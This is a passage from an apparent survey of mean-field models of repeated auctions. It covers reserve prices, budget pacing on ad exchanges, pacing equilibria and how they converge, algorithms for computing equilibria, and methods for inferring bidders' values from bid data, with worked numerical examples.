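Some auction markets are plainly far from random matching. In the road-sealing auctions that Bajari and Ye studied, small firms met the dominant firm repeatedly. In sponsored search, random matching seems a reasonable assumption for popular keywords with many advertisers coming and going, but doubtful for a specialised keyword that attracts the same four firms every day. Iyer and colleagues could reply that advertisers see only aggregate data about their competitors. But with so few rivals, an advertiser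 may be able to infer that someone is reacting to her, without knowing who, if the price of her clicks rises whenever she raises her bid.

### Auction formats and reserve prices

Where the premise does hold, the model can help a seller choose the auction's rules. In one-shot auctions with independent private values and identical bidders, the revenue equivalence theorem implies that first-price and second-price formats earn the same revenue on average, even though winners pay their own bids only in the first-price format. When auctions are repeated, however, the format may affect how much bidders want to learn.

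Iyer and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds for "standard" auctions, in which the highest bid wins and a bid of zero costs nothing. These include first-price auctions and all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids. In a first-price auction, a bidder can calculate her conjoint valuation and then shade it as she would shade a known value in a one-shot auction. If conjoint valuations are uniform between 0 and 1 and each auction has two bidders, someone with a conjoint valuation of 0.68 bids 0.34. This may be less than her expected value, even though the wish to learn raises her bid.

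The same bidders win under either format, so they learn the same things, and their expected payments are equal. In this example, the bidder would pay 0.34 on average when she won a second-price auction. Every equilibrium of the second-price market thus has a counterpart with equal revenue in the other format. Iyer and colleagues also prove the converse, under some conditions. Since either market might have several equilibria, they state the result for the highest revenue each format can produce.

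The theorem does not cover reserve prices (minimum bids), because with a reserve the highest bid does not always win. In a one-shot auction, a reserve loses some sales to bidders with low values but raises the price others pay. In a repeated auction, it also makes it more expensive for bidders to learn their values.

In the equilibrium of the two-value example, the seller earns an average of 0.27 per auction without a reserve. With a reserve of 0.86, newcomers would still bid, and the seller would earn 0.74. With a reserve just below 1, newcomers would stop bidding because learning their value would not be worth the price. Nobody new would discover that v = 1, so revenue would fall to zero once the informed bidders had left. A seller who took the bids as given would instead expect this reserve to earn 0.65, because someone bids 1 in 65% of auctions without a reserve.

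Iyer and colleagues numerically compare two less extreme policies. Under the first, the seller calculates the equilibrium for every possible reserve and chooses the most profitable reserve. Under the second, the seller chooses the reserve that would be best if the current distribution of bids stayed fixed, and bidders adjust to it. In equilibrium, this second seller's reserve is optimal against the bids he observes, but he mistakenly ignores that a different reserve would change how much bidders learn.

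They find that the first seller's gain over having no reserve can be 15–30% larger than the second seller's, depending on newcomers' initial beliefs. The difference in total revenue is smaller. If revenue is 100 without a reserve and 110 with the second seller's reserve, the first seller would earn between 111.5 and 113, or 1–3% more than the second.

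## Repeated auctions with advertising budgets

An advertiser who pays for many auctions from one budget can't treat each auction separately, even if she knows her values. Advertisers usually face this problem on ad exchanges, which auction the space on a web page while the page loads. *Competition and Yield Optimization in Ad Exchanges* (Balseiro, 2013) describes campaigns with a fixed budget and length, during which software bids for the advertiser in many second-price auctions.

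Suppose an advertiser enters 1,200 auctions, each against one rival. Her value for each impression (one showing of her ad) is uniform between 0 and $1, and so is the rival's bid. If she always bid her value, she would spend $200 on average, but her budget is only $100. If she bids her value until the money runs out, she can enter about 600 auctions and earns a profit of $100. If she bids 70.7% of her value, the money lasts the whole campaign and her profit is $183. She spends the same either way, but by bidding less she avoids the impressions that cost nearly as much as they are worth.

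An exact strategy would be much more complicated. Her best bid depends on how much money she has left, how many auctions remain, and how much money each rival has left, because a rival who is about to run out will soon stop competing. Even rounded to the nearest percent, the remaining budgets of ten advertisers have about 10²⁰ possible combinations, and she can't see her rivals' budgets.

### Two approximations

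In *Repeated Auctions with Budgets in Ad Exchanges*, Balseiro, Besbes and Weintraub (2015) replace this game with what they call a fluid mean-field equilibrium, which combines two approximations.

The mean-field approximation treats the highest rival bid, d, as an independent draw from the same distribution in every auction. The advertiser therefore ignores how rivals' budgets run down and how her own bids affect them. The distribution is G(b)^(m−1) if she faces m − 1 independent rivals, and is given by the earlier exponential formula if the number of rivals is Poisson.

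The fluid approximation requires an advertiser's spending to stay within her budget only on average, as if money flowed out at a steady rate. In reality, a run of expensive wins could exhaust her budget early.

Together these turn the game into a simple problem for each advertiser. Suppose she enters T auctions with a budget of B. Winning an impression gives her v − d and uses up d of her budget. Let μ be the value of one more unit of budget, meaning the extra profit she could make with it. She then chooses which auctions to win so as to maximise

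T · E[(v − (1 + μ)d) · 1{win}] + μB,

where 1{win} equals 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. The last term doesn't depend on her bids. Each auction contributes a positive amount if v is more than (1 + μ)d, so she wants to win exactly when d is below v/(1 + μ). In a second-price auction, she can do this without knowing d, by bidding

v/(1 + μ).

If she can afford to bid her full value, a larger budget would gain her nothing and μ is zero. Otherwise, μ is the number that makes her average spending equal her budget. In the example, bidding 70.7% of her value corresponds to μ = 0.41. The most expensive impressions she buys cost 70.7% of what they are worth to her, so an extra dollar would buy impressions worth about $1.41 to her, for a gain of 41 cents.

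Her strategy is now a single number, which doesn't change during the campaign. This simplification introduces some error in her spending, which shrinks relative to her budget as campaigns get longer. If her rival also has a limited budget and both bid half their values, the standard deviation of her spending is about 4% of a $100 budget. With a hundred times as many auctions and a hundred times the budget, it is 0.4%. With 12 auctions and a budget of $1, it is 41%, so the fluid approximation would be poor.

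### When everyone has a budget

The rival's bids in the first example were simply given. An equilibrium also has to satisfy the consistency condition.

Suppose all advertisers are like the one in the example, and each auction is between two of them. If everyone bids her full value, each finds that she should bid 70.7% of it instead. If everyone does that, each finds that she should bid 59.5% of her value, then 54.5%, and so on, approaching 50%. The bids keep falling because a bidder facing lower rival bids pays less for each impression but wins more of them. Here the second effect is larger, so she has to reduce her bids again to stay within her budget.

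There is a quicker way to find this answer when advertisers are identical and there is no reserve price. If all of them divide their bids by 1 + μ, the same advertisers win the same impressions as they would with truthful bids, and every price is divided by 1 + μ. Let S be what each would spend if everyone bid truthfully. Each now spends S/(1 + μ), and setting this equal to B gives

μ = max(0, S/B − 1).

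Here truthful bidding would cost each advertiser $200, but her budget is $100, so μ = 1 and all advertisers halve their bids. Each still wins $400 worth of impressions but pays $100 for them, for a profit of $300. With unlimited budgets, her profit would be $200. The budget limits make the advertisers better off as a group, at the publisher's expense.

When advertisers differ, each group has its own μ. Balseiro proves that an equilibrium exists, and that it is unique if the matrix showing how each group's spending responds to each group's bids is a "P-matrix". For two groups, this means that each group spends more when it bids more, and that the product of these two effects is greater than the product of the groups' effects on each other.

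### Large markets

Balseiro also shows that if everyone else uses the fluid mean-field strategy, an advertiser's relative gain from switching to any other strategy becomes negligible as the numbers of advertisers and auctions both grow. This holds even if the deviating advertiser keeps track of all the information available in the market. One version of the theorem covers campaigns that all run at the same time, and another covers campaigns that start and end at different times.

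Having more auctions makes an advertiser's spending predictable, which justifies the fluid approximation, and having more advertisers makes her less important to each rival, which justifies the mean-field approximation. Part of the argument uses propagation of chaos, as in the model of Iyer and colleagues. The gain is relative because a campaign's total profit grows with the number of auctions, so even a small percentage could be a lot of money.

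### Exhausting a rival's budget

In a small market, an advertiser may be tempted to exhaust her rivals' budgets. The highest losing bid sets the price in a second-price auction, so she can make her rivals pay more when they win by bidding more for impressions she hardly wants. Once they have spent their budgets, she can buy the remaining impressions for nothing if there is no reserve price.

We can calculate how much this would earn her in the example. Suppose there are n identical advertisers and each auction is between two chosen at random. Each advertiser still enters 1,200 auctions with a budget of $100. All but one bid half their value until their money runs out. The remaining advertiser chooses the most profitable bidding rule she can afford, taking into account how fast it uses up the others' budgets. We set spending exactly equal to its average, so the table leaves out the error from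 the fluid approximation.

| Advertisers n | Gain from draining rivals' budgets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.02% |

With two advertisers, she bids 21 cents for an impression that is worth nothing to her, and only 38 cents for one worth a dollar. This raises her rival's spending by 39%, so the rival runs out of money after 72% of the campaign. With ten advertisers, each rival meets her in only one auction in nine, so she could make them run out of money only about 2% early.

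The gain falls faster than 1/n because, in a larger market, her bids affect each rival's budget less, and she therefore also distorts her bids less. Ten advertisers seem to be enough to make the tactic unattractive here, but five may not be. The calculation assumes that the rivals don't react. If their software lowered their bids when they spent too fast, they wouldn't drop out of the market as the tactic requires.

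### What budgets do to reserve prices

Balseiro and colleagues find that a publisher can lose significant profit by ignoring budgets when choosing a reserve price. In the two-bidder example, suppose the publisher can sell any impression that doesn't sell on the exchange for 10 cents elsewhere. If budgets were unlimited, the best reserve price would be 55 cents.

With budgets of $100, the two advertisers in each auction can together spend only 16.7 cents per auction on average. The publisher collects this amount whether the reserve is zero, 55 cents or 90 cents, because a higher reserve makes advertisers shade their bids less. But with a higher reserve, the publisher sells them fewer impressions and has more left to sell elsewhere.

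| Reserve price | Share sold on the exchange | Publisher's income per impression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.7 cents |
| 55 cents | 30% | 23.7 cents |
| 90 cents | 18% | 24.8 cents |

At a reserve of about 90 cents, the advertisers can just afford to bid their full values. A higher reserve would reduce their spending, and the publisher would lose more from this than he gained elsewhere. Setting the reserve without considering budgets costs him about 5% of his income, and setting no reserve costs him a third.

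Balseiro finds that, with the right reserve, a publisher can profitably offer every impression to the exchange first and use the other channel only for what remains. When the publisher tells advertisers more about each viewer, fewer advertisers may want any particular impression, which leaves less competition to keep prices up. Adjusting the reserve can also compensate for this.

### A budget that refills

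Gummadi, Key and Proutiere independently studied budgets in sponsored search. In *Optimal Bidding Strategies and Equilibria in Dynamic Auctions with Budget Constraints*, they also reason that an advertiser can't model each of her many opponents, and assume she treats her environment as independent and identically distributed over time. But their advertiser discounts future profits, and she has a balance that she can top up with income arriving at a constant rate, rather than a fixed campaign budget.

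Her bid therefore depends on her current balance. Suppose V(x) is the most she can expect to earn in the future with a balance of x. If she pays a small price p, her balance falls and she loses about p · V′(x) in future profits. Ignoring the discounting between one auction and the next, she is willing to pay up to the price at which v = p + p · V′(x), so she bids

v/(1 + V′(x)).

This is the earlier formula with V′(x) in place of μ. Both are the value of one more unit of money, but V′(x) changes with her balance, whereas μ stays fixed throughout a campaign. Gummadi and colleagues show how to calculate the shading from a differential equation when the discount rate is close to zero.

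They also prove that mean-field equilibria exist for both second-price auctions and the generalised second-price auctions used in sponsored search, where several advertisers win places on the page. Their model suits an advertiser who adds money indefinitely, while the fluid model suits a campaign with a fixed end.

### Learning the multiplier

An advertiser needs to know the distributions of rivals' bids and of her own future values to calculate μ in advance. For advertisers who know neither, Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, propose "adaptive pacing", in which an advertiser adjusts her bids according to how much she has spent so far.

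In the example, she can afford to spend 8.3 cents per auction. After each auction, she could raise μ slightly if she paid more than this and lower it if she paid less, though never below zero. If each adjustment is 0.01 times the difference in dollars, paying 30 cents raises μ by about 0.002, and losing the auction lowers it by about 0.0008. When she spends an average of 8.3 cents per auction, the adjustments cancel out.

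Balseiro and Gur prove that such strategies perform as well as possible in long campaigns, in a suitable sense, whether rivals' bids are independent draws or arbitrary. They also prove that the multipliers converge if everyone uses these strategies. In large markets with many auctions, no advertiser can then gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy, even one that uses complete information. This explains how a market might reach equilibrium, which the existence theorems do not. But Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, point out that the convergence result relies on a strong assumption about how spending responds to bids.

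Advertisers can control spending in ways other than lowering their bids, and Kim (2017), in *Budget Management Strategies in Repeated Auctions*, notes that different methods lead the market to different equilibria. In the two-bidder example, advertisers could bid their full values but enter only 70.7% of the auctions, chosen at random. Each would still spend $100 but would make a profit of $224 instead of $300, because they would sometimes miss impressions they value highly.

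### Several equilibria, or none that bidding reaches

In a pacing equilibrium, each advertiser has a multiplier between 0 and 1 and bids that fraction of her value for every item. No advertiser may exceed her budget, and only one who spends her whole budget may have a multiplier below 1. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues developed this concept for a given list of items and values, so it doesn't require a distribution of rivals' bids. Second-price auctions can have several pacing equilibria.

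For example, suppose Ann and Beth each have $6 to spend on two batches of impressions, one from the east of the country and one from the west. Ann values the western batch at $100 and the eastern one at $10, while Beth's values are the other way round. The platform can split a batch if their bids tie.

In one equilibrium, Ann and Beth both use a multiplier of 0.6. Ann wins the west by bidding $60 against Beth's $6, Beth wins the east in the same way, and each pays $6. In another, Ann bids her full values and Beth uses a multiplier of 0.1. They tie at $10 for the east, where Beth gets 60% of the impressions for $6 and Ann gets 40% for $4. Ann also wins the west for $1, so she has $1 left. A third equilibrium reverses their roles. The total value of the impressions to the advertisers is $200 in the first equilibrium and $164 in the other two.

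Ann and Beth may also never reach any of these equilibria. If both bid their full values, each faces a price of $10 and has to cut her multiplier to 0.1. But if both do this at once, each pays only $1 for the batch she wants and can afford to bid her full value again. If they keep responding to each other's last bids, they repeat this cycle forever.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium can be hard for a computer. Afiouni and Kroer cite a proof that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Xi Chen and Yuhao Li showed in 2025 that it remains PPAD-complete even if the approximation may be off by a constant factor.

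### When pacing settles down

Afiouni and Kroer explain when these problems do not arise. When a rival raises her bids, an advertiser spends more on the impressions it still wins but loses others, which reduces its spending. Ann and Beth cycle because each wins her preferred batch so easily that, close to the first equilibrium, the other's higher bids raise the price she pays without taking any impressions from her.

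Afiouni and Kroer's condition is that an advertiser's spending responds more to her own multiplier than to all her rivals' multipliers combined. If this holds wherever an advertiser spends exactly her budget, there is only one equilibrium, and repeatedly choosing the best multiplier leads to it. If it holds for all possible multipliers, gradually adjusting multipliers after each auction also leads to the equilibrium. The condition is stricter than Balseiro's P-matrix condition but easier to interpret. Their main model treats impressions as a continuum because, with finitely many items, a small change in bids usually changes the prices but not the winners.

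In the two-bidder example with uniform values, an advertiser's spending rises by about 2% if she raises her bids by 1% from the equilibrium, and falls by about 1% if her rival does so instead. The condition therefore holds, and each round of responses roughly halves the remaining distance to the equilibrium. The condition fails if her multiplier is more than twice her rival's, which means she wins more than 75% of the auctions.

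Afiouni and Kroer derive similar limits for a model in which values vary randomly between impressions. At one level of variation, pacing converges if no advertiser can win more than 86.6% of any type of impression. An advertiser stays within this limit if she always has one rival whose average bid is at least half of hers, or sixteen whose average bids are at least a tenth of hers. These comparisons must hold even when she bids her full values and her rivals' multipliers are as low as they can be.

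The total number of advertisers is therefore a poor guide to whether pacing is stable. Even on a platform with a million advertisers, pacing could be unstable for a specialised audience that one advertiser dominates.

The theory also extends to finite lists of impressions drawn at random, where the error in predicted spending shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of impressions. The guarantee is again weak. With ten advertisers, a million impressions and values up to $1, the error bound that holds with 95% probability is about 9.5 cents per auction, more than the example's whole budget of 8.3 cents per auction.

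Pacing may produce an acceptable outcome even if the advertisers' multipliers never converge. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, prove without assuming convergence that when all advertisers use a natural form of adaptive pacing, they obtain at least half of the greatest possible "liquid welfare", which counts the value each advertiser receives only up to her budget. This guarantee allows large losses, but it covers markets in which the equilibrium may be impossible to find.

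### First-price exchanges

Much of this theory concerns second-price auctions, but as Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian note in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026), most display advertising exchanges now use first-price auctions. First-price auctions make pacing simpler in some ways. A higher rival bid can take impressions from an advertiser without raising the price of those she still wins, so Afiouni and Kroer's condition holds automatically whenever she spends anything. The equilibrium multipliers are unique, and a computer can find them efficiently. In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026), Afiouni and Kroer extend these results to platforms that choose the feasible allocation with the highest total bids and charge winners what they bid.

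However, a first-price pacing equilibrium doesn't describe what a profit-seeking advertiser would do. If budgets are ample, all multipliers are 1, so every advertiser bids her full value and makes no profit. She would do better to shade her bids.

The mean-field approach can include both reasons for bidding less. An advertiser who pays her own bid maximises (v − (1 + μ)b) times her win probability. This equals 1 + μ times the expected profit of a bidder who has no budget limit and values the item at v/(1 + μ). She can therefore divide her value by 1 + μ and then shade the result as she would in an ordinary first-price auction. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), earlier work established that combining these two steps gives an equilibrium. In the two-bidder example, μ is again 1, so an advertiser treats a value of 80 cents as 40 cents and bids 20 cents.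 She still spends $100 over the campaign.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study a harder case, in which each advertiser knows all the values and chooses one multiplier for all her first-price auctions to maximise her profit. If she raises it to win another item, she also pays more for every item she was already winning. Even with two advertisers, two items and no budgets, there may be no equilibrium in which each sticks to a single multiplier. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt there is one. When such an equilibrium exists, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible total value.

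## Computing the bid distribution and estimating it from data

A researcher who knows the distribution of values can compute the equilibrium bid distribution G. With only a record of past bids, the researcher can instead estimate G and use it to infer the values. Advertisers usually rely on a platform's summary of recent bids, which may be incomplete or out of date.

### Guess, respond, update

The simplest way to compute G is to guess it, find the best response for every value, work out the resulting bid distribution, and repeat. Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and bids in a first-price auction must be multiples of 0.2. The first guess is that a rival rounds her value down to the nearest allowed bid, so the five bids from 0 to 0.8 each have probability 20%. Counting a tie as half a win, a bid of 0 wins 10% of the time, 0.2 wins 30% and 0.4 wins 50%. A bidder with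 value v prefers 0.2 to 0 if 0.3(v − 0.2) is more than 0.1v, which is true when v is above 0.3. She prefers 0.4 to 0.2 if v is above 0.7, and she never wants to bid 0.6. These cutoffs give the second row of the table, and repeating the calculation gives the later rows.

| | Bid 0 | Bid 0.2 | Bid 0.4 | Bid 0.6 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| After one update | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
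| After two | 28.6% | 40% | 31.4% | 0 |
| After three | 28.3% | 38.9% | 32.8% | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 28.6% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 0 |

The updates settle quickly because values are spread out, so a small change in G changes the bids of only a few people. With fewer possible values, the same procedure can cycle. Suppose each bidder's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and bids must be multiples of 0.1. Bidders with value 0 bid 0. If those with value 1 all bid 0.1, the best response is 0.2, which always wins and earns 0.8. If they all bid 0.2, the best response is 0.3, and so on up to 0.5. Once they all bid 0.5, bidding 0.6 would earn only 0.4. Bidding 0.1 still beats every rival with value 0 and earns 0.45 on average, so the best response returns to 0.1 and the cycle repeats.

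In the equilibrium of this auction, bidders with value 1 randomise. The iteration can't reach that equilibrium, because the best response to a wrong G is usually a single bid, and everyone with value 1 moves to it at once. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives a simpler example, in which a crowd chooses between left and right and everyone prefers the emptier side. Unless the crowd starts evenly split, the iteration moves it from one side to the other forever.

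The usual proof of convergence requires the update to be a contraction, meaning that it always brings two distributions closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Cui and Koeppl prove that if players pick their best responses from a finite set of strategies, the update is never a contraction unless it gives the same result for every starting distribution. Iteration might still converge, but the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) reports that it rarely does.

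### Averaging and randomising

One remedy is to move G only part of the way towards the new bid distribution. In fictitious play, the steps get smaller so that bidders always respond to the average of all earlier distributions. In the example with values of 0 and 1, a bidder with value 1 could gain between 0.05 and 0.125 by changing her bid if everyone follows any one step of the cycle, but only 0.02 if everyone with value 1 chooses at random among the five bids in the cycle. According to *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024), earlier work proved that the averages converge to an equilibrium under a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that players prefer to avoid what the crowd is doing.

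The other remedy, regularisation, makes bidders respond less sharply. They choose each bid with probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the iteration in the example settles within a few steps. But bidders with value 1 then bid 0.6 or more about 9% of the time, even though these bids earn at most 0.4 and a bid of 0.1 always earns at least 0.45. A bidder could gain about 0.04 by choosing her best bid instead of randomising. At a temperature of 0.01, she would rarely make such mistakes, but the iteration cycles again.

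*Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (2026) describes the same trade-off and finds that averaging allows convergence at lower temperatures. The theoretical guarantees can require very high temperatures. With eleven possible bids, Cui and Koeppl's guarantee requires a temperature more than 55 times a constant that measures how strongly the population affects payoffs. If that constant were 1, a bid that earned one unit more than another would be only 2% more likely. In practice, Cui and Koeppl often find much lower temperatures that work. When the regularised update is a contraction, convergence is fast. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves for one class of games that every step reduces the distance to the regularised equilibrium, though not necessarily to the original one, by at least a fixed proportion.

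Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, tried this on simulated second-price ad auctions with budgets. Their advertisers don't know how payoffs arise, so they learn by trial and error while G is held fixed, and G is updated afterwards. When advertisers chose whichever bid looked best, G was still fluctuating after long runs. When they randomised by the formula above, it settled after about ten updates. In a market of 20 advertisers, an advertiser could still gain 6.5% on average by deviating, compared with 10.1% for an algorithm that tracked only the average bid of rivals and 22% for one that ignored rivals.

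### Solving the full game

In an auction with values drawn independently from a single distribution, mean-field equilibrium and symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium are the same, so any method for finding one finds the other. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for this case when bids come from a finite list. The algorithm searches for a single number, the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value, instead of iterating on G.

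For example, suppose bids must be multiples of 0.2 and the algorithm guesses that a bidder with value 1 earns 0.5. Bids of 0.6 and above can't earn that much, so she bids 0.4. If bidders switch from 0.2 to 0.4 at a value of s, she wins with probability (1 + s)/2. Setting 0.6(1 + s)/2 equal to 0.5 gives s = 2/3. A bidder with that value must be indifferent between bidding 0.2 and 0.4, which determines the value at which bidders switch from 0 to 0.2, 2/7. Repeating this step shows that bidders start to bid 0 at a value of exactly zero, so every value has a bid and the guess was right. A guess of 0.55 would put this last point at 0.24, leaving bidders with lower values without a bid, so the algorithm would try a lower payoff. The search is quick because each extra digit of accuracy adds only a modest amount of work.

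Equilibria can be hard to compute when bidders differ or their values are correlated. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions with discrete values and bids, in which two bidders may hold contradictory beliefs about a third. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which no bidder randomises is then NP-complete, and finding one in which bidders may randomise is PPAD-complete. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) drops the strange assumption of contradictory beliefs and shows that the decision problem is still NP-hard if values can be correlated arbitrarily. For independent values from different distributions, with ties broken by the usual lottery, the problem's complexity was still an open question in July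 2026.

So a single G is exact in the same case that has a fast algorithm. Replacing a hard game with a single G would not usefully simplify it, because that G could be badly wrong when values are correlated. The hardness results concern the worst case, and ordinary auctions may be much easier to solve. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2023) puts values and bids on a grid and repeatedly shifts probability towards bids that would have earned more. With two bidders, uniform values and 20 grid points each for values and bids, the bids gather around half the value, as they should. Symmetric models take seconds to solve, even with dozens of bidders if values are private and independent.

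Researchers do not fully understand why such learning works so well. The first-price auction fails the standard conditions for convergence, although Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, show that if the algorithms converge, they converge to the equilibrium. General theory guarantees only that average play approaches a "coarse correlated equilibrium", in which no bidder could gain by committing to one fixed bid for each value. In first-price auctions, some of these outcomes are far from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, note that gradient learning, which makes small adjustments toward higher payoffs, rules out more deviations than a coarse correlated equilibrium does. In many of the auctions they computed, the remaining outcomes approach the Bayes-Nash equilibrium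 as the grid becomes finer. They say that a full theory has yet to be developed.

Large auctions slow this kind of learning down. In *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that the convergence rate of existing methods in a classic symmetric auction depends on the square of the number of bidders, so ten times as many bidders could mean a hundred times as many steps. This is probably because most bidders in a large single-item auction almost never win, so an algorithm has very little to learn from. Huang and colleagues instead measure how far each bidder is from her best response and reduce that distance. They prove that the speed of their method doesn't depend on the number of bidders when it is close to the equilibrium.

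A researcher can check any bidding rule, however it was produced, by estimating its exploitability. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, do this with a sample of rivals' bids. For a given value, they try every bid on a grid against the sample and record the largest improvement. The error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as long as rivals' bids are spread out. If many rivals bid the same amount, the best deviation could be just above that amount, between two points on the grid.

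### From bids back to values

Economists usually observe bids and want to know the values behind them. In a first-price auction, they can rearrange the earlier equation for a bidder's best bid to give

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) · g(b)).

The right-hand side depends only on bids and the number of bidders. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, used this to show that researchers can recover the distribution of values from bids without assuming its shape. The researcher estimates G and g from the data, calculates a value for each bid, and then estimates the distribution of those values. As *Structural Models of Auctions* notes, she doesn't have to solve for the equilibrium bidding rule.

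The formula gives the correct value in the uniform example. With ten bidders, G(b) = 10b/9 and g(b) = 10/9, so G(b)/g(b) = b and the formula becomes v = b + b/9. A bid of 0.72 therefore implies a value of 0.8.

The density g is the hardest part to estimate. If the researcher's estimate of g at 0.72 is 20% too low, she infers a value of 0.82. A wrong count of bidders can cause a larger error. If she thinks there were five bidders when there were ten, she infers 0.90. She must also decide how much to smooth the data when estimating g. Luo and Wan avoid this choice by using the fact that bids rise with values, and apply their method to highway contracts in California. Their method converges slowly, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. *Inference for First-Price Auctions with Guerre, Perrigne, and Vuong's Estimator* (2019) shows how to calculate the margin of error for the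 original estimator.

The formula assigns a value to almost any bid, so fitting the data is not evidence that bidders behave as the model assumes. A bidder with a higher value never gains by bidding less, though, so if the inferred values fall anywhere as bids rise, something in the model is wrong. The estimates can still be wrong when the bids pass this check. In Krasnokutskaya's study of highway contracts, for example, ignoring a cost component common to all the firms doubled the estimated mark-up.

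### Resampling bids in treasury auctions

Bidders for government debt submit whole demand schedules, so a formula for their chances of winning would be hard to write down. In *Mechanism Choice and Strategic Bidding in Divisible Good Auctions* (2010), a study of Turkish treasury auctions in which winners paid their own bids, Ali Hortaçsu and David McAdams estimate these chances by resampling. For a bidder with nineteen rivals, a researcher draws nineteen schedules at random from the data, with replacement, and finds the cut-off they would have produced together with the bidder's own. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of the cut-off, and hence the win probability W(b) at every bid.

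For a bidder who wants one unit, the best bid satisfies v = b + W(b)/W′(b), where W(b) is the probability of winning with bid b and W′(b) is the rate at which that probability rises with the bid. For a single item, W(b) is G(b)^(n−1), which gives the formula of Guerre and colleagues. In the earlier example with ten bidders and three units, a bid of 0.64 wins 74% of the time, and each extra 0.01 adds about 4.7 percentage points. The inferred value is 0.64 + 0.74/4.7, or about 0.80, which matches her true value. Real bid schedules consist of a few steps, so Hortaçsu and McAdams obtain bounds on values instead of exact figures. They estimate that switching to a uniform price would not have raised revenue significantly.

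Both methods rely on the consistency condition, assuming that bidders' beliefs match the bids in the data. The resampling method depends especially on exchangeability and independence. Drawing schedules at random makes sense only if any bidder could have submitted any of them and if, given public information, one rival's schedule doesn't help predict another's. If a researcher pools schedules from quiet and busy days, she creates auctions with a mixture of bids that no bidder ever faced.

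### Bidding on eBay

On eBay, someone who loses an auction can usually bid for the same product again. Like Johari's bidder who wants only one item, she should bid her value minus what staying in the market is worth to her. If she values a camera at $80 and expects to gain $10 from later auctions if she loses this one, she bids $70. To calculate the $10, she needs a belief about future prices, and researchers typically assume that she expects the distribution of competing bids to stay the same.

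*Dynamic Demand Estimation in Auction Markets* (Backus and Lewis, 2016) studies auctions of compact cameras. Losing bidders often return to bid on other cameras, and their bids help show how much the same person would pay for different models. A researcher who treated a bid as the bidder's value would underestimate demand.

Aaron Bodoh-Creed, Jörn Boehnke and Brent Hickman, in *How Efficient Are Decentralized Auction Platforms?* (2021), analyse sales of Kindle e-readers in many simultaneous auctions. Two keen buyers may end up in one auction while someone much less keen wins another. They estimate that just over a third of the auctions allocate the Kindle inefficiently, and that the loss is 14% of the greatest possible surplus. Running half as many auctions, each selling two Kindles at a uniform price, would remove much of the loss, though sellers would earn slightly less. They also prove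 that the equilibrium of their continuum model is an approximate equilibrium with finitely many buyers and sellers.

Both studies use the assumed belief to turn bids into values, so their estimates can't be evidence for it. For example, if buyers bid less during a temporary glut, a model with a constant G would produce lower value estimates. One could test the assumption by checking whether the same person bids less when unusually many copies are about to go on sale.

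### What bidders themselves see

Iyer and colleagues favour mean-field beliefs as a description of advertisers' behaviour because advertisers see bid landscapes and not each other's strategies. Du, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Infer Your Enemies and Know Yourself* that an advertiser doesn't know how many competitors she has in an auction, and that her competitors change from one auction to the next. But this is better evidence that she lacks beliefs about individual rivals than that she has a correct belief about G.

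A bidder's own records give her a distorted view of the competition. In a second-price auction, she learns the highest rival bid only when she wins. When she loses, she knows only that it was above her own. Suppose the highest rival bid is 20, 50 or 90 cents with equal probability, and she bids 30 cents in 300 auctions and 70 cents in another 300. The highest rival bid averages 53 cents, and a bid of 70 cents loses a third of the time. She will win about 200 times at 20 cents and 100 times at 50 cents. If she looks only at these wins, she will conclude that the highest rival bid averages 30 cents and that a bid of 70 cents always wins.

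Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this. All 600 auctions show whether the highest rival bid was 20 cents, and in a third of them it was. Among the auctions where it was higher, only the 200 in which she bid 70 cents can show whether it was 50 cents, and in half of those it was. The probability of 50 cents is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is correct. Du and colleagues use a neural network to make such estimates separately for each ad opportunity. She cannot use any such method to find where the remaining third of rival bids lie, because she has never bid more than 70 cents. The basic correction also assumes that her choice of bid is unrelated to the competition. If she bids 70 cents only on busy days, it mixes rival bids from busy days with those from other days.

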